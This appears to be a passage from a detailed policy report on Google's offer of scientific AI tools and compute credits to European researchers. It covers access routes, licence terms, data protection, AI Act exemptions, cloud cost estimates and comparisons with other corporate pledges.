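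The most useful finding for a researcher is probably that the way a problem is stated can matter more than the choice of search method. For the uncertainty inequality, every search method improved the old record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. The reformulation produced about 20 times as much improvement as the earlier searches. A research group that receives AlphaEvolve through Google's offer will still need someone who can reformulate problems in this way.

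### Whether the offer includes Gemini

The news reports don't name Gemini, and they seem to use "frontier models" to mean scientific tools. Reuters uses the phrase and then explains that researchers will get access to the companies' "scientific tools". Tech.eu has "frontier models" in its headline and "leading scientific tools" in its summary.

AlphaEvolve would give researchers only indirect use of Gemini. They would submit a problem and get programs back, so they couldn't use it to summarise papers or discuss an experiment. AlphaEvolve also doesn't prove theorems. For one three-dimensional geometry problem, Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve's solution to Deep Think, a reasoning system based on Gemini, which produced a proof. They then used AlphaProof to turn the proof into a form that a computer could check. Neither Deep Think nor AlphaProof is among the five named tools.

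Google's programme for the American national laboratories lists access to Gemini separately from the science tools. Google would probably have named Gemini in the European offer too if it had meant to include it. "Frontier models" therefore more likely means the specialised tools, and researchers would probably have to pay for Gemini, possibly with their credits.

The same uncertainty applies to Gemini for Science, Google's collection of research tools based on Gemini. It includes Co-Scientist, which Google introduced in February 2025. A researcher describes a goal in ordinary language, and several AI agents search the literature, propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them. Co-Scientist can therefore work on questions that AlphaEvolve can't, such as which existing drug might help against a disease. But language models do the ranking, so a top-ranked hypothesis may still be wrong, and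 a laboratory has to test it. Google has given the American laboratories access to Co-Scientist, but no report of the European offer mentions it or Gemini for Science.

Leaving out Gemini would matter less to researchers who only want to improve an algorithm, since they would have AlphaEvolve and could try the simple methods for about $20 per problem. Researchers whose solutions can't be scored automatically can't use AlphaEvolve, so the omission would matter more to them. A general model or Co-Scientist might be the only Google system that could help them.

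## What researchers can already use without the offer

Before Google made its offer, academics in Europe could already use all five tools in some form, and most of the routes were free. These were the main ones in late 2026:

| Tool | Route | Main limits | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Free website | 30 jobs a day, 5,000 tokens per job, common small molecules only | No |
| AlphaFold 3 | Weights on request | Google decides on each request | No |
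| AlphaGenome | Free API | DNA sequences go to Google's servers | No |
| AlphaGenome | Downloadable weights | Needs a high-end chip | No |
| AlphaGenome Atlas | Free website | Precomputed predictions only | Planned through Google Cloud |
| WeatherNext 3 | Forecast data on request | No weights | Yes, but users can't pass on live data freely |
| WeatherNext 2 | Downloadable weights | Users must credit Google | Yes |
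| WeatherNext 2 | Paid cloud service | Google approves each project | Yes, but not for competing products |
| AlphaEarth Foundations | Published data | One embedding per calendar year | Yes |
| AlphaEarth Foundations | Data for other periods, in private preview | Google selects the users | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve | Paid cloud service | A licence for each user, plus usage charges | Yes |

### What the offer could add

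Google hasn't explained how recipients' access will differ from these routes, so we can only infer the likely benefits from the limits that the offer could remove.

For AlphaFold 3, the offer's main benefit would be computing time. The free website is enough for a biologist who needs a few structures, but *AlphaFold Server*, a training page from the European Bioinformatics Institute, lists a limit of 30 jobs a day. Testing 10,000 pairs of proteins would take about 11 months at that rate. The website also accepts only small molecules from a fixed list, so researchers can't use it to test a newly designed drug.

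Researchers can avoid both limits by running the model themselves, so a group that already has the weights and a suitable computer would gain little from the offer. According to the request form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, Google tries to answer requests for the weights within two to three business days but can refuse anyone. Boston University tells its researchers to expect a reply within a few hours to a few days.

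AlphaGenome was available only through an API until 28 January 2026, when Google DeepMind released the weights. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026), more than 3,000 scientists had used the API by then, and the model can run on a single H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. A university with such a chip can score as many mutations as it has time for. Others could use Google's credits to rent one.

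The offer could add more for WeatherNext. Anyone with a Google account can fill in a form to get WeatherNext 3 forecasts, including all 64 in the ensemble, without a paid contract. Access usually takes five to seven business days. However, Google lists only WeatherNext 2 and two older models for download. To find out how a warmer Mediterranean would have affected a particular storm, a researcher has to change the starting conditions and run the model again. Researchers can do this with WeatherNext 2, but the published access options don't allow it with WeatherNext 3.

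Google also rents out WeatherNext 2 on its own machines. *Accessing WeatherNext on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* tells users to get their project approved and then request a chip quota, because the default quota is zero. The offer could shorten this process. But anyone can already try a smaller version of the model in a free online notebook, so a group that only wants to learn how it works doesn't need the offer.

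Direct access to AlphaEarth Foundations may be where the offer would help most, but researchers who need only annual maps can already use the annual embeddings Google has published. The CC BY 4.0 licence lets anyone reuse them, even commercially, if they credit the source. Since July 2026, Google has also paid the cost of downloading them from its cloud storage.

But Google hasn't released the model's weights, and embeddings for other periods are in private preview. According to Google Maps Platform's *Introducing Custom Satellite Embeddings, powered by AlphaEarth Foundations*, customers can request periods as short as five days. Selected academics could get a free sample, but applications closed on 1 September 2026, six weeks before the offer. If the offer includes this service, researchers could map winter wheat by growing season.

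Researchers can already use AlphaEvolve, so the offer probably adds mainly credits. The system was in private preview until 9 July 2026, when Google opened it to all its cloud customers (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Researchers need a project with billing and a Gemini Enterprise licence for each user, although a trial licence is enough (Google Cloud, *Install and Configure AlphaEvolve*). Google also charges for using the API. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) notes that the announcement contains no prices, which makes it hard for a university to budget for a long search.

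Researchers may have a cheaper way to try a related system. Quartz reported in May 2026 that they could register for Computational Discovery, an experimental tool that Google developed partly with AlphaEvolve. Groups that can arrange their own access to a language model can also use OpenEvolve.

Technical help could be more useful than credits, since experts get much better results from AlphaEvolve than beginners do. Oak Ridge, an American national laboratory, got an early look at the system through Google DeepMind's "accelerated access program" and worked with the AlphaEvolve team to connect it to the laboratory's Frontier supercomputer. The Europeans would get AlphaEvolve three months after any company could buy it, and no report of the offer mentions help from Google's engineers.

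Google Cloud also gives academics up to $5,000 in credits for a research proposal. The maximum is a third of the $15,000 each researcher would get if the offer's $3 million were split equally among the 200.

### Why Google restricts access

The restrictions on AlphaFold 3 began with a dispute over its publication. In May 2024, Google DeepMind described the model in the journal Nature but didn't release the code or weights, so researchers could use it only through the website.

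Google DeepMind said this would support research while protecting its commercial interests, according to Data Phoenix. Competitors with a free copy could have used the model to discover drugs, as Isomorphic Labs does. That is an understandable reason for a company to keep a model private, but Google also wanted the recognition that comes with a scientific paper.

More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter criticising Nature for publishing the paper without the code. They argued that other researchers couldn't test the claims properly or build on the work. Nature's editors replied that companies pay for much of the world's research and often don't publish it, so journals should work with them to make more of it public.

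Later events mostly support the critics on testing. Škrinjar and colleagues needed thousands of predictions with many different small molecules to show AlphaFold 3's weakness on unfamiliar structures, and the website's fixed list of molecules would have ruled out most of that experiment. The editors' argument also has some merit, because even the incomplete paper helped the Chinese company Baidu and the American start-up Chai Discovery build similar models, which both released within months.

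On 11 November 2024, Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3 and made the model's weights available for non-commercial research, as The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reported. It avoided a similar dispute over AlphaGenome by releasing that model's weights on the day Nature published the paper.

Google has been more generous with weather models. Google DeepMind released WeatherNext 2 on 6 August 2026 and allowed commercial use. It said it wanted to help weather agencies, researchers and non-profits make better decisions and build local versions. Google probably gave up little by releasing the model, since it announced WeatherNext 3 about four weeks later.

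Google has thus tended to open its scientific models several months after announcing them. The promised "frontier" access would be much more useful if the 200 researchers got new models during those months than if they got the versions everyone else can download.

### Ownership, training and spin-off companies

A university's lawyers would have the most to check with the two biology models. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025), Google does not claim ownership of the predictions users generate, but warns that other users may get the same predictions. A university therefore can't assume that a prediction belongs to it alone.

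Researchers may publish predictions from AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome, but they have to attach Google's conditions, which also bind anyone who reuses the data. Google's ban on commercial use still applies if a group puts the predictions in a public database. This conflicts with Horizon Europe, which normally expects grant holders to publish their data under an open licence such as CC BY. Horizon Europe allows exceptions for legal constraints, so a group can manage the conflict if it plans for it. The published WeatherNext and AlphaEarth data are already under CC BY, so they don't cause this problem. Google applies this licence to WeatherNext data once the time being forecast is at least an hour in the past, so studies of old forecasts are covered.

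Google also restricts training other models on its models' outputs. Researchers may not use AlphaFold 3's predictions to train a similar structure predictor, although Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 partly on predictions from an older version. This restriction could affect RAISE doctoral students, who must develop AI systems, not just use them. A student could still train a structure predictor on measured structures from the Protein Data Bank.

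The rules for AlphaGenome depend on whether researchers use the API or the model weights. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service* prohibits training similar models on the results. The terms for the weights prohibit training more generally, with some exceptions. Users may modify the model, but Google treats a new model trained to imitate AlphaGenome as a derivative, which can't be used commercially either.

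Researchers' rights to use WeatherNext 2 depend on where they get it. Google Cloud customers may not use its forecasts to create similar models, except through fine-tuning that Google has authorised. Researchers who download the weights may use the forecasts this way, because the CC BY licence has no such restriction. For a group planning to develop its own weather model, downloading WeatherNext 2 is therefore better than spending credits on the hosted version.

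Spin-off companies face the strictest limits. Suppose a university group uses AlphaFold 3 to find where a possible drug attaches to a protein, and some of its members then start a company. The company can't run AlphaFold 3 or use the group's predictions in its commercial work. It would have to repeat the analysis with a model licensed for commercial use, such as Boltz-2, and might get a different answer. Monash University's *AlphaFold 3* advises researchers to seek legal advice if their project has, or may later have, commercial interests.

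Horizon Europe projects often include companies as partners, but a university may not use AlphaFold 3 or AlphaGenome for research on a company's behalf. It also may not share AlphaGenome's predictions directly with a company, although the company can read them in a scientific publication. A consortium would have to keep its work with these models separate from any work for its company partners, or use another model. AlphaEvolve is easier to use in commercial projects, since Google sells it to companies that use the resulting programs in their business.

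Google's *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* (2025) allows companies to build products from live WeatherNext forecasts, but Google can introduce fees with a month's notice. The 2025 version also excludes residents of South Korea. South Korean institutions can join RAISE's thematic networks, so a network with a Korean partner would need to check whether the exclusion still applies.

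Google can end a university's right to use AlphaGenome, and the university would then have to delete its copies of the weights. Google also limits its total liability to $500. It could negotiate better terms for recipients of the offer, but nothing published so far indicates that it has.

### Patient data

Hospitals need to know what data leaves their computers, because EU data protection law treats genetic data as especially sensitive and removing a patient's name may not make it anonymous. Downloading AlphaGenome's weights is therefore usually safer than using its API. To study a single known mutation, researchers could also send the API the standard reference sequence with only that mutation added. This reveals much less than a patient's own sequence, though a very rare mutation could still help identify someone.

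Researchers can use AlphaEvolve on problems involving patient data without sending the data to Google. Google's service generates programs, and the hospital runs and scores them on its own computers. This protects data better than code, because the user still has to send Google the starting program and the scores, although InfoQ suggests that it helps organisations with code they can't share. Researchers also need to check that the program and the background material contain no patient records.

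Google prohibits the clinical use of AlphaGenome wherever it runs. A hospital may use it to find a mutation worth investigating, as the researchers did with DNM1, but may not rely on the prediction to diagnose or treat the patient. These uses are hard to separate in rare-disease research, because the same doctors may be looking for the cause of a child's disease and treating the child. They would need to confirm the result with a separate validated test before using it in the child's care.

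### When a hosted model changes

Other scientists can repeat an analysis most easily with the same version of the model. With AlphaFold 3, they can run the same weights with the same input and random seeds, but each group has to request its own copy from Google, and a group that Google refuses cannot repeat the predictions. The website is less reliable for repeating an analysis because its developers keep changing it.

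Published data can change too. On 17 November 2025, Google replaced the AlphaEarth embeddings for 2017 with a version that uses additional radar images. Someone who had measured how a forest changed between 2017 and 2020 might now get a slightly different answer. The published embeddings come from version 2.1 of the model, whereas Brown and colleagues tested version 2.0, but Google reports no notable difference in the test results. Google labels each image with the model and dataset versions, so researchers can record which ones they used. It also promises at least a year's notice if it expects to change how it delivers the data.

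Google still provides WeatherNext 2 forecasts to existing projects but recommends WeatherNext 3 for new ones. A researcher comparing forecasts from different years could mistake the switch between versions for a change in the weather's predictability. Anyone who needs a fixed version can keep a copy of the WeatherNext 2 weights. Their CC BY licence can't be withdrawn from users who follow its terms, so the right to use them is more secure than the right to use a copy of AlphaGenome.

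AlphaEvolve searches are the hardest to repeat. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* describes a configurable mixture of language models hosted by Google. Once Google retires one of those models, nobody can repeat the same search, and even with identical models, a second search would probably produce different programs by chance. This matters little if others can check the result, but more if a paper compares search methods or reports how often AlphaEvolve succeeds. Researchers should at least publish the winning program, the scoring function, and the models and settings they used.

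### The AI Act's exemption for research

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A separate exemption covers research and development on an AI product before it goes on the market or into use, but not tests in real-world conditions. University researchers who build a model only to study gene activity would normally be exempt from the Act. They would still have to follow data protection law and Google's terms.

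The AI Act's research exemption depends on why someone developed a model and put it into service, while Google's licence for the AlphaGenome Atlas depends on who uses it and for what. The Next Web's *Google's map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease* (2026) equates the two, arguing that the exemption depends on the boundary between the Atlas's free academic access and the commercial access Google is preparing. If Google sells access to a model, it can hardly argue that the model exists solely for research, even if most users are academics. The same problem applies to AlphaEvolve. This doesn't subject every academic user to heavy regulation, since the Act's strictest duties apply to particular uses, such as some medical software, and not to mathematical problems such as circle packing.

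The word "solely" is harder to apply to projects that are partly academic and partly commercial. According to a January 2026 paper in npj Digital Medicine, cited by The Next Web, goals change, the original intention is hard to prove, and academic and commercial work often overlap within one project.

Suppose a university hospital trains a model to rank mutations in patients with rare diseases and uses it only for research, so the exemption applies. Later, a spin-off company wants to sell the model to other hospitals as a diagnostic tool. The exemption would no longer cover it, and the tool would probably count as high-risk because it would be medical software that needs an outside safety assessment. The company would then need detailed records of the training data and tests, which the researchers may not have kept.

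The case is less clear if a company helps fund the model from the start and the hospital begins using it during the research. The exemption for product development covers laboratory work but may end when doctors start using the results in patient care. The partners could reduce the risk by keeping the research version separate and documenting the training data from the beginning. These precautions wouldn't be enough to let them sell a model based on AlphaGenome, because Google's licence prohibits commercial use even where the AI Act allows it.

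## How much $3 million in compute credits is

Shared equally among 200 researchers, $3 million comes to $15,000 each, but Reuters reported "up to 200" researchers, so the shares could be larger. With 40 researchers, the average would be $75,000. If all 200 took part and 20 heavy users got half the credits, those 20 would also average $75,000 each, and the other 180 would average about $8,300.

An even share of $15,000 would pay for about seven weeks of one researcher's time, at €100,000 a year including overheads. The same amount goes further when spent on computing, but how much further depends on what the researcher runs and how long they can wait for it.

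### Converting credits into chip-hours

The basic calculation is a division:

hours = credits ÷ price per chip-hour

Google Cloud's *加速器优化型定价*, the Chinese edition of its price list for AI machines, listed eight H100 chips at $88.49 an hour in May 2026, or $11.06 per chip. This is the on-demand price, for a machine that runs until the customer stops it. At that price, $15,000 buys 1,356 hours on one chip.

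Researchers who can wait pay much less. With "flex-start", a customer joins a queue and gets the chips when they become free, for up to a week at a time. Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* listed one H100 at $4.79 an hour on these terms in September 2026. "Spot" machines are slightly cheaper, but Google can take them back at any time, so researchers running long calculations have to save their progress regularly.

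| Chip and terms | Price per chip-hour | Hours for $15,000 | Hours for $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, on demand | $11.06 | 1,360 | 271,000 |
| Nvidia H100, flex-start | $4.79 | 3,130 | 626,000 |
| Nvidia H100, spot | $4.51 | 3,320 | 665,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (newer), flex-start | $8.06 | 1,860 | 372,000 |
| Nvidia A100 (older), flex-start | $2.00 | 7,500 | 1.5 million |
| Google TPU v6e, flex-start | $1.35 | 11,100 | 2.2 million |
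| Nvidia L4 (small), on demand | $0.71 | 21,200 | 4.2 million |

An L4 does far less in an hour than an H100, so the rows show what a researcher can rent, not which chip is the best value. The hours are approximate because prices differ between regions and Google had scheduled a change in its flex-start prices for November 2026.

At the flex-start price, $15,000 pays for one H100 running continuously for 130 days. The whole $3 million would pay for about 71 H100s running for a year.

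### What an average share could pay for

The next table uses the flex-start prices. Its figures are based on assumed speeds of one AlphaFold 3 run per minute on an H100 and one mutation per second for AlphaGenome, and on assumed sizes for the fine-tuning run and the AlphaEvolve search.

| Work | Approximate cost | Number for $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 run with one seed | 8 cents | 188,000 |
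| AlphaFold 3 run with 1,000 seeds, for an antibody | $80 | 188 |
| Mutation scored with a downloaded copy of AlphaGenome | 0.13 cents | 11 million |
| Mutation scored with AlphaGenome as a paid service | 0.55 cents | 2.7 million |
| WeatherNext 2 ensemble of 64 forecasts | $2 | 7,000 |
| Fine-tuning a model on eight H100s for two days | $1,840 | 8 |
| Coding request to Gemini 4 Argon | 18 cents | 83,000 |
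| AlphaEvolve search with 5,000 proposals | $2,700 | 5 |

For most structural biologists, $15,000 is plenty. At the free AlphaFold website's limit of 30 jobs a day, 188,000 runs would take 17 years. Large complexes are much more expensive. Doubling the number of tokens quadruples the size of AlphaFold 3's table of pairs and increases eightfold the work of comparing each pair with each possible third token. Users can also waste credits by running the search for related sequences on the H100 machine, because the search uses ordinary processors and they pay for the expensive H100 chip while it is idle.

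The cost of using AlphaGenome depends mainly on whether a researcher uses Google Cloud's paid service or installs a copy of the model's weights. Google Cloud has charged an access fee for its AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome services since 16 November 2026, on top of the price of the machine, according to its *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The fee is $2 per chip-hour for AlphaFold 3 and $15 for AlphaGenome. An hour of AlphaGenome on an H100 would therefore cost $19.79, and $15,000 would last 758 hours. A university that installs its own copy of the weights on the same rented chip pays only $4.79 an hour, so $15,000 would last more than four times as long.

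Because of these fees, it matters more whether recipients have to pay for the tools out of their credits. The offer is worth considerably more to a group that doesn't want to install AlphaGenome itself if Google waives the fee. Otherwise, about three-quarters of what the group spends on AlphaGenome will go on access to a model that academics can download for free.

The weather estimate assumes running WeatherNext 2 on a TPU v5p, which costs $2.10 an hour. A climate group could afford thousands of experiments with altered starting conditions. WeatherNext 3 needs about 27 chip-hours per ensemble, so a similar experiment would cost around $56 on the same chip, if Google let researchers run the model.

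### Fine-tuning is affordable, training a large model is not

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on new data. A materials group might fine-tune an open model of the forces between atoms on its own measurements of battery compounds. A two-day run on eight H100s uses 384 chip-hours and costs about $1,840. Eight such runs are enough to try a few settings and repeat the best one, but a doctoral student could easily use that many while finding mistakes in the data.

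Even if all 200 researchers pooled their credits, they could not pay to train a large language model. Meta reported using 1.46 million H100-hours to train the smallest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and 30.8 million to train the largest. At $4.79 an hour, the smallest would cost $7 million and the largest $148 million. The full $3 million would cover less than half the cost of the smallest, which was already far from the frontier when Google made its offer.

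The credits could still pay for some training. Many scientific models are much smaller than language models, and a group with a good dataset could train one from scratch for a few thousand dollars. RAISE doctoral candidates, who have to develop AI systems themselves, could use the credits for that.

### Tokens for Gemini and AlphaEvolve

Google sells its language models by the token. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, introduced that model as Google's "latest frontier model" on 13 October, the day before the European offer. It costs $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million tokens of output:

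tokens = credits ÷ price per million × 1,000,000

For $15,000, a researcher could send Gemini 4 Argon 3.75 billion tokens or get 750 million back. Every real request uses both. Faisal (2026), in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*, takes a typical coding request with 20,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output:

(20,000 × $4 + 5,000 × $20) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.18

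The credits would pay for about 83,000 of these. Google counts the model's reasoning as output, so a difficult question with a one-line answer can cost more than an easy one with a long answer. Researchers who don't need answers immediately can send requests in batches at half price. Those who want their data processed in a particular region, as a hospital might, pay 10% more.

The same request cost 9 cents until 1 December, when Google doubled its introductory price for Argon. Anyone planning to spend credits on Gemini could therefore buy half as much as when Google announced the offer. But recipients might never have had the lower price, because Google gives the introductory discount as credits back on a customer's "net spend", and someone who pays with free credits may not have any.

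AlphaEvolve costs three times as much per token as the Gemini model it uses, because Google charges the model's normal price plus an agent fee of twice that price. With Argon, the total is $12 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. A proposal about as long as Faisal's coding request would cost 54 cents, so a search with 5,000 such proposals would cost $2,700.

With Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a cheaper model, the same search costs about $1,010, so $15,000 would pay for 14 searches instead of five. Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheaper model needed only about twice as many calls on a simple problem, so it makes sense to start with one. A group could also avoid the agent fee by connecting an open system such as OpenEvolve directly to Argon, which would reduce the cost to $900.

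None of this includes running and scoring the programs that AlphaEvolve writes. If each of 1,000 programs needs 100 hours of computing on L4 chips, this would cost about $71,000, nearly five times an average share.

### Comparison with a $100,000 project

An ambitious project with a frontier language model could use far more than an average share. For example, a research group might spend $100,000 on having a team of AI agents work on one hard problem. That would pay for about 556,000 requests to Gemini 4 Argon of the size in Faisal's example, at 18 cents each.

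An average share would cover 15% of this hypothetical project. The whole $3 million would pay for 30 projects of this size, but probably not 30 discoveries, because some projects would fail. Most academics who use a language model to write analysis code or read papers will spend far less.

The same project may cost less if the group waits. Newer and smaller models often catch up with older and larger ones, which lowers the cost of a given level of performance. If that cost falls by a factor of k each year, the cost of the same work after t years is:

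future cost = cost today ÷ kᵗ

Nobody can be sure what k will be for original research. If costs fell by three quarters each year, the $100,000 project would cost $25,000 after one year and about $6,000 after two. If costs halved each year, the project would cost $25,000 after two years.

The price of a particular model can also rise, as Argon's did, so a researcher saves money mainly by switching models. A researcher who always needs the best model available may save nothing.

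A fixed program such as AlphaFold 3 needs the same calculations every time, so its runs become cheaper only when chips do or when somebody makes the software more efficient. Waiting to use the credits therefore makes more sense for a mathematician using Gemini than for a biologist predicting structures, provided that the credits don't expire first.

### Expiry, storage and other charges

Google hasn't announced when the credits expire. If researchers had 12 months to use them, the average share would be $1,250 a month, or about 260 H100-hours. Few projects use computing that evenly. An experimental group may spend most of a year collecting data and then need all its computing within a few weeks. Most of RAISE's doctoral candidates can't start before the middle of 2027, so they would lose most or all of a 12-month allowance that began in October 2026.

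The chips are also only part of a cloud bill. According to GMI Cloud's *Google Cloud GPU Cost Explained* (2026), Google charges separately for disks, saved copies of disks and network traffic. GMI Cloud sells competing services, but Google's price list confirms the charges for disks. The H100 prices already include ordinary processors, memory and temporary storage, so the separate charges are mainly for data that researchers keep or move.

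A disk costs money for as long as it exists, even when no chip is running. Storing one thousand gibibytes (about a terabyte) on a fast disk costs $170 a month, or $2,040 a year, which is 14% of an average share. On Google's standard disks, it costs $480 a year. Small datasets cost little to store. The 3.2 gigabytes of embeddings for the Romanian sunflower map would cost about 12 cents a month on a standard disk.

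Moving data out of the cloud can cost more than researchers expect. At an assumed 10 cents per gigabyte, copying 10 terabytes of simulation results back to a university would cost $1,000. Analysing the results in the cloud and downloading only the summary is usually cheapest, but it makes a group more dependent on Google Cloud.

Beginners can lose credits much faster through carelessness. A machine with eight H100s costs $88.49 an hour on demand, even when idle. If a student forgets to switch it off for the 60 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning, that costs about $5,300. A full week uses up almost all of the $15,000, and the university may have to pay for any use beyond that. Google Cloud can send an alert when spending reaches a limit, but the alert doesn't stop the machine.

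Credits also don't guarantee that a chip will be available. Constantin (2026), in *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research*, writes of similar American pledges that "Credits are not capacity". Companies sell the same machine time to paying customers, and nobody has explained how they will reserve any for scientists. If Google treats European recipients like ordinary customers, they will need its approval for a quota of chips and may have to queue for them. A group with free computing time on a public European supercomputer could do its heavy calculations there and save the credits for Google's own services.

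### What the credits cost Google

The $3 million is the value of the credits at Google's prices, and Google's discounts suggest its costs are much lower. Eight H100s cost customers $88.49 an hour on demand, but $38.86 with a three-year commitment and $38.32 with flex-start. If Google at least covers its costs at the flex-start price, $3 million of on-demand use costs it no more than $1.3 million.

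Recipients can reduce that gap by choosing cheaper machines. Someone who spends $15,000 on flex-start machines gets more than twice as many chip-hours as someone who uses on-demand machines, and costs Google correspondingly more. Credits spent on model fees cost Google much less. Once Google has built AlphaGenome, another hour of use costs it little beyond the machine, which it charges for separately, so each $15 in credits spent on the access fee costs it almost nothing.

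Spheron, a company that rents out chips, lists H100s at $2.39 an hour on its own service, about $6.88 at Amazon and $12.29 at Microsoft. At Spheron's price, the 3,130 hours that $15,000 buys from Google on flex-start terms would cost about $7,500. A researcher who needs only H100 time and can use any supplier would do about as well with $7,500 in cash. The credits could be worth more to a hospital with strict rules on data, which might not accept the cheapest supplier.

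Buying the hardware is a less useful comparison. Spheron puts the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $35,000, so $15,000 wouldn't buy one. The buyer would also need a server, electricity and someone to maintain it. But a university's own chip can run for years, while the credits pay for 130 days of continuous use. Several groups that pooled cash to buy a chip could therefore get more computing than they would from credits, if they kept it busy.

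Google's cost also depends on demand for its chips. An hour on a chip that would otherwise sit idle costs little more than the electricity, but if a paying customer is waiting for that chip, Google also loses the sale. Credits that expire unused cost Google nothing.

### How the offer compares with other gifts

Several companies promised computing or money to scientists in the months around Google's offer, mostly in larger amounts.

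| Giver | Stated value | Period | Recipients | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, European offer | $3 million in credits, plus model access | Not announced | Up to 200 researchers | Promised; recipients not named |
| Google, July 2026 | $40 million in AI tokens and credits | One year for Gemini; otherwise not stated | Genesis Mission researchers and staff of US national laboratories | Committed |
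| Five US companies, October 2026 | $2.4 billion in AI tools and credits, including $150 million from Google | Five years for Nvidia's part; otherwise not stated | Genesis Mission | Pledged |
| Nvidia, for US science | $1 billion, also part of the $2.4 billion | Five years | Universities, quantum computing, cloud providers serving government | Committed; division not published |
| Nvidia, for UK safety research | $250 million in compute | Five years | Universities and other safety researchers | Nothing contracted |
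| Google.org, AI for Science | $36 million in funding, plus credits and technical help | Six months of technical help | 17 projects worldwide | Recipients selected |
| Six other RAISE pledgers | No values published | Not stated | European researchers | Pledged |

Google's American commitment of July 2026 is the closest match, because it includes the same five tools. Its stated value of $40 million is 13 times that of the European offer. But Kohli and Narain (2026) explain in *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery* that it also provides a year of Gemini access for tens of thousands of people, including managers and administrative staff. If 20,000 people shared the $40 million equally, each would get $2,000, compared with the European average of $15,000. The Americans who win Genesis Mission awards will presumably get far more than $2,000, but Google hasn't published how much of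 the total is for them.

The $40 million pays for things that no report of the European offer mentions, most importantly Gemini. One American laboratory has already connected Gemini to its microscopes. Steven Spurgeon, a materials scientist there, told Google that calibration now takes about 13 minutes instead of more than 90. A European materials group would probably have to spend its credits on tokens for a similar project.

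Constantin reports that Google pledged $150 million in AI tools and credits to American science at a White House summit on 8 October, six days before the offer in Dublin. That is 50 times the value of the European credits. The article doesn't make clear whether the pledge includes the $40 million from July, so adding the two could count the same gift twice. Google and Anthropic pledged the least of the five companies, at $150 million each. OpenAI pledged $200 million, the chip maker AMD $500 million and Nvidia $1 billion. These figures add up to $2 billion, which is $400 million less than the total in the article, and the article doesn't explain the difference.

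Nvidia's pledges are harder to compare with Google's because they cover several kinds of spending. According to *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026), the money will support university research, quantum computing and cloud companies that serve the government. Nvidia hasn't published a breakdown, so universities could get most of it or very little. Spread evenly over five years, the $1 billion comes to $200 million a year.

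Nvidia's British pledge became public on the same day as Google's offer. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, reports that the pledge would provide $50 million of compute a year, nearly 17 times Google's total for Europe. Nvidia still had to choose the cloud providers and agree terms with them. The providers are Nvidia's partners and use its chips, so some of the value would return to Nvidia as sales. Dina also notes that the gift is "valued at" $250 million rather than priced at that amount, and the same caution applies to Google's $3 million.

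Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, gives more to individual projects. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with the power of AI*, its page on the $36 million science fund, lists 17 projects, an average of about $2.1 million each. That is over two-thirds of the $3 million in credits Google has promised all 200 European researchers together. The projects also get six months of free help from Google employees. Three are led from Europe: one by the Austrian institute AITHYRA with EPFL in Switzerland, one by the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics with Eindhoven University of Technology, and one by the University of Cambridge.

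That fund has a much narrower purpose than Google's European offer, since each winner had to propose a specific project in health or climate research. It also provides funding and cloud credits separately. Google.org did the same in an earlier science fund, which Verdict describes as $20 million in cash and $2 million in credits. Adding the two together would overstate what credits can do, because a laboratory can use cash, but not credits, to hire the person who runs the calculations.

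Google first gave $3 million to a single European institute, INSAIT in Sofia, in 2022 for computing and scholarships, according to the company, and later added cloud resources and doctoral places. The 2026 offer has the same headline value, but it is spread over up to 200 people and includes no reported cash.

The most relevant comparison would be with the other companies and foundations in the RAISE pledge scheme, but The Brussels Times gives no values for their pledges. Their gifts may also be hard to price. For example, a publisher could let researchers analyse millions of its articles with AI, which would cost it little but might save a group months of negotiations. A large stated value would not prove that such a gift was more useful than Google's.

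## Europe's own computing and its reliance on American suppliers

European researchers can already get large amounts of computing time without a company's help. The main provider is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers together. It has deployed 12 machines, according to its publication *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Two, JUPITER in Germany and Alice Recoque in France, are exascale systems, which can do a billion billion calculations a second.

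EuroHPC also oversees 19 AI factories, which are computing centres that combine a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help people use it. Thirteen smaller "antennas" connect other places to these centres. The factories offer free, tailored support mainly to start-ups and small companies, but academics can also apply for time on the supercomputers.

### How researchers get time on a public supercomputer

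Researchers, companies and public bodies in the participating countries apply through EuroHPC's access calls. An academic doesn't need a RAISE grant, and pays nothing if the research is open and the results will be published.

The wait depends on how much computing time a group wants. Under the 2025 rules, a group that wanted to test or adapt its software could apply in any month and usually got access within about two weeks. Large research projects competed in calls with fixed deadlines and waited roughly four to six months. Outside scientists reviewed their proposals. A separate call for AI research had more frequent deadlines and a shorter wait.

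EuroHPC awards time in node-hours. A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer, and often has four AI chips. Awards for testing and development have typically been a few thousand node-hours, and awards for AI research tens of thousands. Most awards last up to a year.

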